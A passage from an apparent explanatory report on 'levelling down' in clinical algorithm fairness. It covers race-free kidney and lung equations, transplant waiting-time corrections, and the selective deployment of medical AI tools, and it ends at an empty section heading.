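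- Using the tool costs the patient something, such as a charge or discomfort about AI. The doctor cares about the patient but also wants the payment for using the tool.
- If the tool is less accurate for disadvantaged patients, a doctor who follows its wrong advice for one of them faces liability. If it is equally accurate, that liability disappears.

The firm decides how accurate to make the tool for each group, and then doctors decide when to use it. If liability is negligible, the firm chooses an accuracy of ½ + *f*/*κ*ₓ for the advantaged group and ½ + *βf*/*κ*ᵧ for the disadvantaged one. Here *f* is the fee, *κ*ₓ and *κ*ᵧ measure how costly accuracy is to achieve for each group, and *β* is the size of the disadvantaged group relative to the advantaged one. Under a mandate for equal accuracy, the firm chooses ½ + (1 + *β*)*f*/(*κ*ₓ + *κ*ᵧ) for both.

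An invented example shows how both groups can lose. The groups are the same size, and improving accuracy costs three times as much for the disadvantaged group. The right treatment is worth 100 units of welfare to a patient, using the tool lowers the patient's welfare by 11 units, and the doctor gives the payment as much weight as 10 of those units.

| | Advantaged group, no mandate | Disadvantaged group, no mandate | Both groups, with mandate |
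|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the tool | 74% | 58% | 62% |
| Patients for whom doctors use it | 46% | 14% | 22% |
| Effect on welfare, per 100 patients | +69 | −91 | −99 |

Both groups lose, the advantaged group because its tool gets much worse and the disadvantaged group because doctors use a slightly better tool on more people who don't need it. A doctor with no idea which treatment is right has a 50% chance of choosing correctly, so a tool that is 62% accurate is worth 12 units to the patient and costs 11. If the doctor is already 55% sure, the tool is worth only 7 units and leaves the patient 4 units worse off, but the doctor still uses it because the payment outweighs that loss.

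The model's formulas show why the doctor's payment matters so much. When liability is negligible, a tool changes a group's average welfare by

(*m* − *c*)² − *s*²

where *m* is the tool's accuracy above 50%, *c* is its cost to the patient, and *s* is the weight the doctor gives the payment, with *c* and *s* measured as shares of the value of the right treatment. Greater accuracy reduces this figure only when *m* is less than *c*. But when *m* is less than *c*, the tool costs every patient more than it is worth. A mandate can therefore hurt the disadvantaged group in this way only if the tool was already doing that group more harm than good, as it was in the example. The real problem there is that doctors earn money by using a bad tool.

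When liability is substantial, a mandate can also do harm by removing the fear of being sued, which may have kept doctors from overusing the tool on disadvantaged patients. But a mandate helps the disadvantaged group and hurts the advantaged group if the firm's fee is high enough, or if doctors lose money or reputation by using AI. Because the paper is theoretical, it can't show how often a mandate would backfire.

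The paper is more useful as a guide to how firms respond to a demand for equality. In the example, the mandate raises the disadvantaged group's accuracy by 4 points and lowers the advantaged group's by 12. The gain doesn't require the loss, because the firm has no fixed budget and can improve each group's accuracy separately. If the rule instead required at least 62% accuracy for every group, the same firm would leave the advantaged group at 74%. Pressure on the developer improved the tool for the disadvantaged group, but the demand for equality also let the firm comply cheaply by lowering the advantaged group's accuracy.

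Liability without a mandate has mixed effects in the model. Under some conditions, a little liability makes doctors use the tool less for disadvantaged patients, while more liability pushes the firm to improve the tool's accuracy for them. Weak enforcement may therefore be worse than either strong enforcement or none, since it discourages doctors without giving the firm much reason to improve the tool.

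### When the lost accuracy was never real

Developers measure accuracy against labels in the data, and sometimes the labels are wrong. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used algorithm that identified patients for extra care. Mittelstadt and colleagues explain that algorithms of this kind can underestimate the needs of minority patients by using the cost of their care as a stand-in for how ill they are. Less is spent on patients with poorer access to care, even when they are just as ill. According to *AI Model Design and Physician Liability*, the algorithm identified fewer Black patients for extra care although they were sicker.

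In a case like this, an apparent loss for the better-served group may not be a loss of care for anyone who needs it. Suppose a programme has 200 places for extra care, and groups A and B each have 100 patients who need one. An algorithm trained on costs gives 140 places to A, reaching 80 of the patients who need care, and 60 to B, reaching 50. After developers retrain it on measures of illness, it gives each group 100 places and reaches 85 patients who need care in each.

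Group A has lost 40 places, yet more of its sick patients get care. With illness as the label, the algorithm's sensitivity for A rose from 80% to 85%. Some healthy people in A with high medical bills lost a place, but their claim to it was weak. An auditor who still used costs as the label might find that sensitivity for A had dropped from 90% to 65%, and conclude that the developers had levelled A down.

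This fully answers the charge of levelling down, but it defends only correcting the label. If the developers had kept the cost label and added a fairness penalty, the algorithm would still have chosen people by cost. It might have given B more places and still passed over many of B's sickest patients.

Biased labels can also be a reason not to lower anyone's accuracy. *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* describes a model that warns intensive-care staff when a patient's circulation is likely to fail within 12 hours. Hospital records had no direct label for circulatory failure, so the developers used high blood lactate together with low blood pressure. Neurological patients often receive drugs that keep their blood pressure up, so the label may not work for them. As with the mislabelled chest X-rays, part of any accuracy gap between these patients and others may come from the label,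 and that would be a poor reason to lose real warnings for everyone else.

To use this justification, developers have to measure both groups again with a better label, such as a specialist's review of a sample of cases or the diagnoses patients later received. If group A's loss disappears, the group was not levelled down. If the loss remains, the developers need another reason for it.

### Repairing past injustice

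Group A's better results may come from injustice. Researchers may have recruited mostly from A for decades, while B had less access to the clinics where they collected data. On this view, A's patients have no right to keep an advantage they got unfairly, and society may take it away to repair the injustice.

Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down can be justified when it removes an unfair advantage that keeps other people out. One of their examples is a college that admits only graduates of men's schools. If the college drops that requirement, men lose an advantage and women can compete for places. They also suggest that policymakers might lower performance for a historically advantaged group in every algorithm used in some sector, to give others a fairer chance.

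That makes sense where people compete, as they do for jobs and university places. It makes much less sense in screening, because a missed cancer in group A doesn't create an opportunity for anyone in group B. Health may be partly competitive, since healthy people do better at work, but that would also be a reason to make people in group A ill by other means, which hardly anybody would accept.

The injustice is a reason to help group B, which pure levelling down doesn't do. It also puts the burden on the wrong people. Patients in A may have benefited from unfair research, but those who lose most are the ten whose cancers the clinic now misses, and they are no more responsible for that research than the thousands of healthy people in A who lose nothing. The hospitals, governments and companies that ran or funded the research have a much stronger duty to make up for it, which they can do by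 collecting better data on B and buying more scans.

Past injustice can still matter in a linked trade. If the clinic's appointments are full and B's patients have had worse care for years, a cancer found in B may deserve extra weight. That is how the prioritarian justified moving from 88/83 to 85/85. The clinic needs to explain that weight to the people in A who lose their scans. It has no reason to miss cancers in A when nobody in B gets the appointments.

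### What someone would have to show

According to Mittelstadt and colleagues, a justification for levelling down has to start with a goal that people have independent reason to accept, such as ending an unfair exclusion, and show how the loss serves that goal. Strict egalitarians can skip this because equality is itself their goal. Someone who must obey a law that requires strict equality can skip it too, but then the question is whether the law is justified.

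The evidence also has to be about the particular use, because the same error can do very different harm in different places. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of facial recognition. If police use it to find wanted people in a crowd, a false match can lead to an unjustified arrest. If officials use it to check that migrants are complying with their visas, a failure to recognise someone could contribute to a deportation. A clinic would have to say what happens to a patient in group A whose cancer the model misses, including how often a doctor finds it anyway and how long that takes.

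Any justification for levelling down would also have to compare it with a less equal option that does less harm, and with changes outside the model. Fairness methods work with the data they are given, so they leave out options such as collecting more data or paying for more appointments.

A clinic that justifies the loss by appealing to trust needs attendance figures for both groups, and one that appeals to pressure on the developer needs a date for ending the loss and evidence that the developer is responding. Mittelstadt and colleagues found that people who build fair algorithms seldom ask whether such justifications hold. Most levelling down is unintentional, and developers may not know there is a loss to justify.

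## What happened when race was removed from kidney and lung equations?

No one appears to have documented a case of levelling down an AI system in clinical use, but doctors have changed simpler prediction formulas for fairness. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that more and more institutions, and whole fields of medicine, are giving up tools that adjust for race. The kidney and lung function formulas are useful examples because researchers have compared the old and new versions group by group.

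### How the kidney equation works

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is how many millilitres of fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute, adjusted for body size. Doctors can measure it by injecting a substance and timing how fast the body clears it, but laboratories usually estimate it from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys filter poorly.

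People with equally healthy kidneys can have different creatinine levels, partly because muscle produces creatinine, so the equations adjust for age and sex. For two decades they also adjusted for race, because earlier studies had found higher average creatinine in Black participants than in others with the same measured GFR. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026), the adjustment dates from 1999 and rested on studies with few Black patients and on a false theory about creatinine. The 2009 version, by the research group CKD-EPI, had a firmer basis, with data on 8,254 people, 2,601 of them Black. It multiplied a Black patient's estimated GFR by 1.159.

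For a man with creatinine above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, the 2009 equation is

GFR = 141 × (creatinine/0.9)^−1.209 × 0.9929^age × 1.159 if he is Black

In 2021 the group refitted the equation to the same data without race:

GFR = 142 × (creatinine/0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

The difference matters most near a treatment threshold. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* explains that patients in the United States can start to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant once their GFR falls to about 20. Under the 2009 equation, a 50-year-old white man reached 20 at a creatinine level of about 3.4, and a Black man of the same age at about 3.8. Under the 2021 equation, both reach it at about 3.6, so the Black man qualifies earlier than before and the white man later.

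### Who lost accuracy

The new equation gives the same result to two people of the same age and sex if their blood tests match, but it may not do so for two people with the same kidney function. Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, compared estimated with measured GFR in 4,050 people, 579 of them Black. The table shows the median error, the share of estimates within 30% of the measured value, and the share that placed the patient in the correct one of six GFR ranges.

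| Equation | Median error, Black patients | Median error, others | Within 30%, Black/others | Right range, Black/others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, creatinine with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 85.1%/89.5% | 63.2%/68.5% |
| 2009, race multiplier left out | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 86.4%/89.5% | 59.2%/68.5% |
| 2021, creatinine without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 87.2%/86.5% | 61.8%/66.7% |
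| 2021, creatinine and cystatin C without race | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high | 90.5%/90.8% | 68.4%/70.2% |

The 2021 creatinine equation, introduced for fairness, appears to have levelled down if only the size of the median error is counted. That error stayed almost the same for Black patients and rose from 0.5 to 3.9 units for everyone else, which nearly closed the gap between the groups. When the direction of the error is also counted, the gap more than doubled. The old equation overestimated GFR in both groups, by 3.2 units more in Black patients. The new one underestimates GFR in Black patients and overestimates it in others, a difference of 7.6 units.

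The other measures are inconclusive. For Black patients, the share of estimates within 30% rose by about two points, but the share in the right range fell by more than one. With 579 Black participants, neither change is large enough to be sure of. The losses for other patients are clearer, at three points on the first measure and nearly two on the second.

The old 2009 equation may also have been more accurate for Black patients than the table suggests. The studies measured GFR by different methods, and when Inker and colleagues corrected for this, the equation was right on average for Black patients and underestimated GFR for others. If their correction is right, the 2021 equation made estimates less accurate for Black patients too.

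No single creatinine equation without race could have been accurate for both Black and non-Black people. Inker and colleagues varied the share of Black people in the data used to fit the equation from 0 to 100%. This changed the size of each group's error, but the difference between the two groups' errors stayed the same. Liang and colleagues described this situation, in which a model that can't use group membership links the results of two groups it could otherwise serve separately.

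How to judge the 2021 equation therefore depends on what it replaced. Some American institutions had already dropped the race multiplier from the 2009 equation without changing the rest, which made Black patients' estimates 7.1 units too low. At those institutions, the 2021 equation halved the error for Black patients by increasing it for everyone else. At laboratories that still used the multiplier, it made estimates less accurate for other patients with no clear gain for Black patients, which is close to levelling down if judged by accuracy alone.

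The last row of the table shows a better option, the 2021 equation that uses both creatinine and cystatin C. Cystatin C is a blood protein that also shows how well the kidneys filter, and equations based on it alone never needed a race term. Compared with the old creatinine equation, the combined equation puts more patients of each group in the right range, and more of each group's estimates fall within 30% of the measured value. The median error for non-Black patients still rises from 0.5 to 2.9, so the equation doesn't level up on every measure. It also needs a second test, which many laboratories didn't run routinely.

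A joint task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology nevertheless recommended that all US laboratories immediately adopt the race-free creatinine equation. According to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, the task force spent ten months weighing approaches against six criteria, including accuracy, the availability of tests, the consequences for care and whether an approach centred on patients.

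### Diagnoses and drug doses

Removing race lowers GFR estimates for Black patients and raises them for everyone else, so doctors diagnose more kidney disease in Black patients and less in others. Inker and colleagues expected some Black patients to get earlier treatment, but warned that others would get a diagnosis they didn't need or miss out on drugs that doctors avoid when GFR is low. Among other patients, they expected some disease to go undiagnosed and some people to take drugs that their kidneys can't handle.

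The US label for metformin, a common diabetes drug, rules it out for patients whose GFR is below 30. With the new equation's typical errors, a Black patient whose true GFR is 32 gets an estimate of about 28 and loses the drug, while a white patient whose true GFR is 27 gets an estimate of about 31 and keeps it. The old equation would usually have got both decisions right.

The doses of some drugs depend on GFR. Doctors often calculate the dose of carboplatin, a chemotherapy drug, by adding 25 to the patient's GFR and multiplying the sum by a target such as 5. A patient of average size with a GFR of 60 should get 425 milligrams. If the estimate is 3.9 units too high, the dose rises by about 5%, which is unlikely to matter much. If the estimate is 30% too high, the dose rises by 21%. The share of non-Black patients whose estimates were off by more than 30% in either direction rose from 10.5%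 to 13.5%.

Cancer patients may face larger errors than these because, as *GFR Evaluation Among Patients with Cancer* (2026) points out, the studies behind the equations typically excluded them. Inker and colleagues projected the effects on diagnosis from a national survey and didn't follow patients, so their warnings about treatment are predictions, though reasonable ones.

Removing race can also leave patients outside the United States worse off. According to *Evaluation of Race-Neutral Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in an Indian Population*, early data showed that the 2009 equation already overestimated GFR in India. The 2021 equation gives non-Black patients even higher estimates. The 2009 equation had only two racial categories, Black and non-Black, so it treated Indian patients as if they were white Americans, and removing race did not correct this.

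### Giving back time on the transplant list

In June 2022 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets US transplant rules, required hospitals to use race-free estimates of kidney function for new patients on the kidney list. The change didn't help Black patients whose place on the list still reflected an old estimate. The network then approved a correction, which UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation* dates to 5 January 2023. Hospitals had to search laboratory records for the date when each Black candidate would have qualified without the race multiplier, and backdate the candidate's waiting time to that date.

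Khazanchi and colleagues studied the results of the change in 181,314 transplant candidates, 31.1% of them Black, HealthDay reports. By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had been credited with a median of 1.7 years of extra waiting time. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the transplant rate among Black patients rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings just after the change and then levelled off, while the rate among other patients didn't change significantly. In a commentary on the study, the physician Ebony Boulware wrote that the findings suggest the policy did not harm patients of other races.

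That conclusion is probably too strong. Donated kidneys are scarce, so moving one person up the list moves others down. If every extra kidney that went to Black patients had come from other candidates, the loss would have been spread over more than twice as many people. It would have been about 2.4 transplants per 1,000 listings, which is harder to detect. The total number of transplants also rose during the study, which could have hidden a loss. Because the study compares rates before and after a date, it can't show how many of those kidneys other candidates would have received without the correction.

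Even if some non-Black candidates missed out on a transplant, the correction was a linked trade and not levelling down, because the places they lost went to other patients. It is also easier to justify than most linked trades. The network sets priority partly by how long a patient's kidneys have been failing, and if the old multiplier overestimated Black patients' GFR, it understated that time. Non-Black candidates who moved down the list had no claim to places that depended on the mistake, much as people at low risk of cancer have no claim to a scan meant for people at higher risk.

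This argument is weakest on the size of the 2009 equation's error. If the equation overestimated Black patients' GFR by 3.7 units, as it did in the uncorrected data, many of them did qualify too late. If it was right on average, as the corrected data suggest, some of the returned waiting time is better seen as compensation for other disadvantages. The case for compensation is strong, since Black Americans are more than three times as likely as white Americans to have kidney failure and less likely to get a transplant. But that case doesn't depend on the equation's accuracy, because it appeals to past injustice and priority for the worse off.

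Fewer than one in three Black candidates received credit for extra waiting time. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* found that 109 of 274 eligible patients at one hospital gained between one month and 21 years. Another 104 lacked the laboratory records they needed. People who saw a doctor years before their kidneys failed are more likely to have those records, so the correction may have missed the Black patients with the worst access to care. The transplant network, OPTN, revised its requirements from September 2025 (*Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*, 2025).

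### Lung function

Spirometry measures how much air a person can breathe out, and how much of it comes out in the first second. Doctors compare the result with the value expected for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. In 2012 the Global Lung Function Initiative, an international research group, published equations that gave separate expected values for different racial groups. A decade later it introduced a single set of equations called GLI Global, which the American Thoracic Society recommended in 2023. *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* notes that "race neutral" describes how doctors choose the equation, because GLI Global is itself a weighted average of the race-specific equations.

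Suppose two veterans, one Black and one white, each breathe out 2.8 litres in the first second. In this invented example, the old equations predict 3.4 litres for the Black veteran and 4.0 for the white one, while GLI Global predicts 3.7 for both. The US Department of Veterans Affairs bases part of its disability payments on the percentage of the predicted value that a veteran achieves.

| | Black veteran | White veteran |
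|---|---|---|
| Old equations | 82%, no disability rating | 70%, rated 30% disabled |
| GLI Global | 76%, rated 10% disabled | 76%, rated 10% disabled |

The two men have the same lung capacity, but under the old equations only the white veteran was compensated for lost capacity. Under the new equation, both get the same disability rating, which is lower than the white veteran's previous rating.

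Diao and colleagues (2024) estimated the effect of the change across the United States by applying both sets of equations to breathing tests from a national health survey and scaling the results up to 249 million people. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *How to cover the new race-free lung function calculator* explains the study to reporters. The table shows the estimated change for the two groups with the largest shifts.

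| Outcome | Black people | White people |
|---|---|---|
| Findings of impaired breathing without blocked airways | 2.34 million more | 5.37 million fewer |
| Moderate or severe chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 428,000 more | 1.10 million fewer |
| Moderate or severe impairment ratings at work | 638,000 more | 938,000 fewer |
| Adults whose lungs would bar them from firefighting | 754,000 more | 1.27 million fewer |
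| Yearly disability payments to veterans | $1.10 billion more | $0.52 billion less |

These figures are projections of what would happen if everyone adopted GLI Global. The firefighting estimate covers adults who work with dust or fumes, most of whom will never apply to be firefighters. The Department of Veterans Affairs has also questioned the study's estimates.

Whether a row counts as a gain depends on what the result is used for. A lower score helps a veteran who wants a disability payment and hurts someone who wants to be a firefighter. For surgical patients, it can help or hurt. An earlier study found that surgeons were less likely to recommend removing lung cancers from Black patients when they interpreted breathing tests with race-neutral equations. The operation would have cured some of those patients and seriously hurt others.

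### Did anyone's lung results get less accurate?

For kidneys, researchers could compare each estimate with a measured GFR. Expected lung function has no comparable measurement, so Diao and colleagues tested how well each set of equations identified people who were breathless, had been in hospital in the past year, or later developed lung disease or died. The two sets never differed by more than 0.011 on a measure much like AUROC, and neither was consistently better.

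GLI Global works more like a change of threshold than a change in accuracy. At the usual cut-off for abnormal results, it generally raised sensitivity and lowered specificity for Black patients, and did the opposite for white and Hispanic patients. Some white patients whose lung disease the old equations would have caught are now told their lungs are normal. Compared with the old equations, GLI Global harms those of them who would have benefited from an earlier diagnosis.

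Black patients could have gained without that loss. Doctors could have judged everyone by the expected values for white people, which would have been just as race-neutral. White patients would have kept their results, and doctors would have found more disease in Black patients than under GLI Global. But there would have been more false alarms among healthy Black people, and more of them would have been barred from some jobs. In diagnosis, the change therefore resembles the mixed change in the invented clinic, where one group's threshold fell and the other's rose separately.

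The same goes for disability payments, because the money white veterans would lose doesn't pay for the increase to Black veterans. The department could rate both men in the example at 30% if it were willing to spend more. Someone can still defend the lower rating by arguing that the old equations gave the white veteran too high a rating, but that argument needs evidence about how disabled he is.

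Lung transplants are different because donated lungs are scarce, so moving some candidates up the waiting list moves others down. On the 2020 US list, switching to GLI Global would have moved Black and Asian candidates forward by an average of 21 places, or about four days, and white and Hispanic candidates back by about four places, or one day. These average effects are small, though one candidate would have waited two and a half weeks longer. US lung allocation stopped using spirometry in 2021, so the choice of equation no longer affects it.

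### Should race be an input at all?

Critics of race-free equations argue that these equations reduce accuracy for the patients whom errors would harm most. Hsu and colleagues, in *Race, Genetic Ancestry, and Kidney Function in CKD* (2021), found that leaving race out of creatinine equations produced larger errors. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* found that the misclassification persisted even after accounting for other factors that affect creatinine. On this view, a doctor who ignores race knowingly uses a worse estimate, and a Black patient who loses access to a drug as a result has been harmed for the sake of a principle.

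One common reply is that race is a social category, not a biological one. It groups people with very different ancestry, and a patient with one Black and one white parent can get either result depending on which race is recorded. Race is therefore a crude input, but a crude input can still reduce the average error, and in the 2009 data it did. The reply better supports finding and measuring whatever race stands in for. Cystatin C does this for kidneys, and Hsu and colleagues found that designated race made no difference to the accuracy of equations based on it.

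The reply works better for lungs, where the old expected values may themselves have been biased because researchers set them by testing people who seemed healthy. If polluted air, poor housing or hard jobs had already damaged the lungs of many Black participants, the equations would have treated that damage as normal. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* (2025) cites studies in which low lung function carried a similar risk of death regardless of race. It also cites studies in which race adjustment did not improve predictions and may have hidden emphysema in Black patients. If the old values were biased, GLI Global partly corrects the bias, as retraining the extra-care algorithm on illness did.

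This can't be the whole explanation, because genetic ancestry also contributes to differences in lung function. Diao and colleagues say further research is needed to determine whether the new findings in Black patients are undetected disease or false alarms. And if the old values for Black people were too low because the healthy sample included people who were ill, that was a reason to raise those values, but not to lower the values for white people, as averaging the two did.

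US law leaves room for hospitals to keep race in these equations or remove it. The federal rule on decision support tools, § 92.210, calls for health providers to reduce the risk of discrimination but doesn't require them to remove race. A federal court left the rule in place when it struck down other parts of the wider regulation in October 2025 (Federal Register, 2026). A hospital that keeps a race term because it makes estimates more accurate for Black patients could therefore defend that choice under the rule, though a hospital that can afford the cystatin C test has little need for the term.

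## Is it levelling down to withhold a tool that works well only for some patients?

Doctors were already using the kidney and lung equations when they changed them. Developers of a new AI tool may learn that it works badly for some patients before any clinic depends on it. They can then leave its accuracy alone and decide who gets it. Goetz, Seedat and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization*, set out three options:

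- Delay: nobody gets the tool until it works equally well for all.
- General deployment: everyone gets it now, despite the risk to the patients it serves badly.
- Selective deployment: clinics use it where it is safe and send other patients to a clinician.

In the invented clinic, doctors working alone find 75 of every 100 cancers in each group. The table shows the original model, which finds 80 in group B, and a worse version, which finds 70 there.

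| Option | Cancers found, A/B, if the model finds 80 in B | Cancers found, A/B, if it finds 70 in B |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | 75/75 | 75/75 |
| General deployment | 90/80 | 90/70 |
| Selective deployment (A only) | 90/75 | 90/75 |

If the model finds 80 cancers in B, both groups do best under general deployment. Selective deployment would miss five more cancers in B and find no more in A, so the clinic would be keeping a useful tool from B because it helps A more.

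If the model finds only 70, selective deployment is best for both groups. Under general deployment, five people in B would go home with cancers that a clinician would have found, and this would not help A, because the model can be used for A alone. General deployment still finds ten more cancers in total than delay, so a manager who looked at the total might prefer it.

So for group B, the tool should be compared with the care its members would otherwise get, even if it works better for A. *An apparent quandary* applies this reasoning to polygenic risk scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants. With one breast-cancer score, a result one standard deviation higher is associated with about 45% higher odds of the disease among white, Asian and Hispanic women, but only 23% higher odds among Black women. The paper calls it unfair to withhold such scores until they perform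 equally, since every group can benefit. The score does give doctors some information about Black women's risk, but these figures don't show whether acting on it does these women more good than harm.

### The argument for selective deployment

The fullest defence is *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare*, by Robert Vandersluis, who also co-wrote Goetz's paper, and the philosopher Julian Savulescu. Their argument rests on four claims:

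1. The tool would harm patients in the underrepresented group, because its developers had too little data on people like them.
2. Those patients' care does not get worse when other people get the tool.
3. The benefit to the well-represented group is large and urgent.
4. Nobody can get the missing data quickly, even with enough money.

If the first claim is true, clinics shouldn't use the tool on the underrepresented group. If the other three are also true, delaying the tool means that people in the well-represented group die without anyone being protected.

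Vandersluis and Savulescu's easier case is an algorithm that helps women with breast cancer choose treatments. Its developers trained it on the records of almost a million women. Only one man gets the disease for every 100 women, and men differ in their hormones and in how the disease appears, so the developers could not simply apply what they had learned from women to men. Men with breast cancer are also 35% more likely to die of it than women are. Vandersluis and Savulescu still think it would be wrong to make women wait until the algorithm works for men.

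Melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, is a harder case. About one dark-skinned patient gets it for every 30 light-skinned patients who do, and dark-skinned patients tend to be diagnosed later and do worse. Unlike men as a group, they have suffered a long history of injustice in medicine, which may be one reason researchers have so little data on them.

Developers trained Google's skin-disease model, which later powered a phone app called DermAssist, to recognise 26 conditions using 16,530 samples, of which only 46 came from people with the darkest skin type. They tested it on another 4,146 samples, only one of which came from that group, so its measured accuracy for the darkest skin could only be 0% or 100%. Google said it gathered more data before releasing the app in Europe in 2021, but there are no public figures on how the app performs in use. Vandersluis and Savulescu therefore pose a hypothetical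 case in which the app helps light-skinned people with melanoma and harms dark-skinned ones, and ask whether Google should then offer it only to light-skinned users.

They answer that it should, while urgently gathering more data. They consider the objection that this is like turning dark-skinned people away from an emergency room. They reply that a hospital can end that kind of exclusion by changing its policy, but no policy can produce an accurate algorithm without the data. They admit the distinction is not clear-cut, since the data may be missing because nobody tried hard enough to reach these patients.

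They also admit that Google, then worth $1.5 trillion, could probably have paid for representative data, but they assume for the sake of argument that money could not solve the problem. That assumption matters a lot because selective deployment lets a company profit from its own neglect if it could have bought the data and didn't.

The argument also requires that using the tool would harm the excluded group. If DermAssist's extra errors on dark skin were mostly false alarms, and these led more people to see a specialist in time, the app might benefit dark-skinned patients overall. Vandersluis and Savulescu would then offer it to everyone and publish its accuracy for each group.

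Developers who withhold a tool from some patients owe it to them to explain why, to say when they can expect to be included, and to give priority to collecting data on them. Health services should make it easier and cheaper for these patients to see a clinician, and train clinicians to assess them better. Regulators should check that there is a good scientific reason for the staggered release and that the developer is carrying out its plan on time. The more disadvantage a group has suffered, the harder everyone should work to include it, even when each extra patient costs more to include.

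### How far delay resembles levelling down

Suppose again that the model finds only 70 cancers in group B. If the clinic delays, it finds 75 cancers in each group, when it could have found 90 in A and 75 in B by using the model only for A. Delaying closes the gap, but the clinic misses 15 more cancers in A and finds no more in B. Goetz and colleagues treat this as a form of levelling down. They write that, in the breast-cancer case, one could make women's care equal to men's either by making the predictions for women less accurate or by withholding the algorithm completely.

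Withholding the tool has the same outcome as levelling down, but it may not be the same kind of act. As with a change of threshold, it matters whether the tool is already in use. Switching it off takes away care that patients in group A had, while delaying a new tool only withholds a benefit.

Delay can also protect group B. Selective deployment works only if clinics can tell which patients to exclude, and the patients a model serves badly may not belong to any group that a hospital records. If the clinic can't separate A from B, it has to choose between deploying the tool for everyone (90/70) and delaying it (75/75). With delay, the clinic finds five more cancers in B and 15 fewer in A, which makes delay a linked trade. Vandersluis and Savulescu favour delay in that situation, because deploying the tool would make disadvantaged patients worse off to benefit others.

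Delaying the tool for everyone might also bring group B a better one sooner, because it gives the developer a reason to hurry. Suppose that under selective deployment the developer would take five years to build a model that finds 85 cancers in B. If delay cuts this to two years, the two policies break even, because the clinic misses 30 cancers in A during those two years and then finds 30 more in B over the next three than it would have under selective deployment.

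That calculation assumes groups of equal size. If A has 30 times as many cancers as B, as in the melanoma case, two years of delay would miss 900 cancers in A to find 30 in B. A cancer found in B would have to count 30 times as much as one missed in A to make up for the delay. Vandersluis and Savulescu appeal to Parfit's priority view, which gives extra weight to the worse-off, but they stress that this weight has limits. (They also say that Temkin advocates levelling down, which is unfair to him.) Their argument therefore depends heavily on the disease being rare in the excluded group, and they warn against extending it to common diseases such as diabetes.

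Withholding the tool may also slow development of the better model. A developer with no sales has less money to spend on data, and other groups have a reason to ask for a tool once it has proved useful for one group.

### The case against selective deployment

Medicine neglected some groups, so researchers have little data on them and developers build tools that don't work for them. Selective deployment then gives the benefit to everyone else. Each step looks reasonable, yet the neglected groups end up further behind. *Toward Safe and Ethical Implementation of Health Care Artificial Intelligence* warns that AI can concentrate benefits among well-represented patients and compound existing injustice. Goetz and colleagues think exclusion is easier to defend when it follows a biological difference, such as sex in breast cancer, than when it follows a social category. They add that biology and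 social history are often entangled, as they are for skin colour.

Vandersluis and Savulescu reply that anyone who objects to one group benefiting before another must also deny women the breast-cancer algorithm. Their example refutes the claim that benefits must always arrive together, but not the narrower objection to delays caused by earlier neglect, since men are missing from breast-cancer data mainly because few men get the disease.

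A company that can sell a version for the majority may also never have enough incentive to pay to include anyone else. Vandersluis and Savulescu accept that a vague promise of a later version would encourage companies to leave the others out, and that developers may never include some very small groups.

*Design and user experience testing of a polygenic score report* describes two companies, Ambry Genetics and Myriad Genetics, that at first offered polygenic scores only to people of European ancestry. Ambry later stopped offering its score, leaving patients of every ancestry without it, while Myriad launched a breast-cancer score validated for women of all ancestries. Two companies are too few to show what usually happens, but Myriad's decision shows that exclusion need not be permanent.

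Group labels are also a crude guide to whether the model will work for a patient. Suppose that 60 of group B's 100 cancers look like those in the training data. The model finds 52 of these but only 18 of the other 40, for a total of 70. Clinicians working without it find 75, including 30 of the 40 unfamiliar cancers. A clinic that compared group averages would therefore exclude everyone in B from the model. If it could instead use the model for the familiar cases and send the rest to clinicians, it would find 82 cancers, seven more than if it excluded the whole group.

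Goetz and colleagues describe several ways to sort patients case by case. A second program can flag scans unlike the training data, or the model can estimate its own uncertainty and pass doubtful cases to a doctor. However, these methods can fail on the same unfamiliar patients as the model. If the sorting program in the example wrongly sent half of the unfamiliar cases to the model, the clinic would find 76 cancers, barely more than clinicians find alone. Goetz and colleagues therefore recommend keeping a human involved whenever the result directly affects a patient. Sorting by case can also send most of a marginalised group to clinicians, which has much the same effect as a label.

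Finally, the excluded group's care may get worse. Feldblyum Le Blevennec (2025), in *Selective Deployment of AI in Healthcare*, argues that as clinicians rely more on algorithms, they may lose the skills that excluded patients still depend on. The risk is greatest for small groups, such as people with rare diseases, who may need human experts indefinitely.

Evidence from colonoscopy, where AI helps doctors spot growths in the bowel, is mixed:

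- Budzyń and colleagues, whose study *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, followed 19 experienced doctors in Poland. The share of their unassisted examinations that found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before AI arrived to 22.4% in the three months after. The study wasn't randomised, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the fall.
- Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors in Norway before, during and after they used AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before and 27.2% after, which is no significant change. Inexperienced doctors didn't lose skill either, though some did few examinations in the last phase.

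If clinicians' detection in group B fell by about a fifth, as in the Polish study, they would find 59 cancers instead of 75. Selective deployment would then result in 149 detected cancers, 90 in group A and 59 in group B, which is one fewer than under delay. The Norwegian results suggest that such a large fall is unlikely, but neither study covers the decades-long period that worries Feldblyum Le Blevennec.

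### When every group gains, but unevenly

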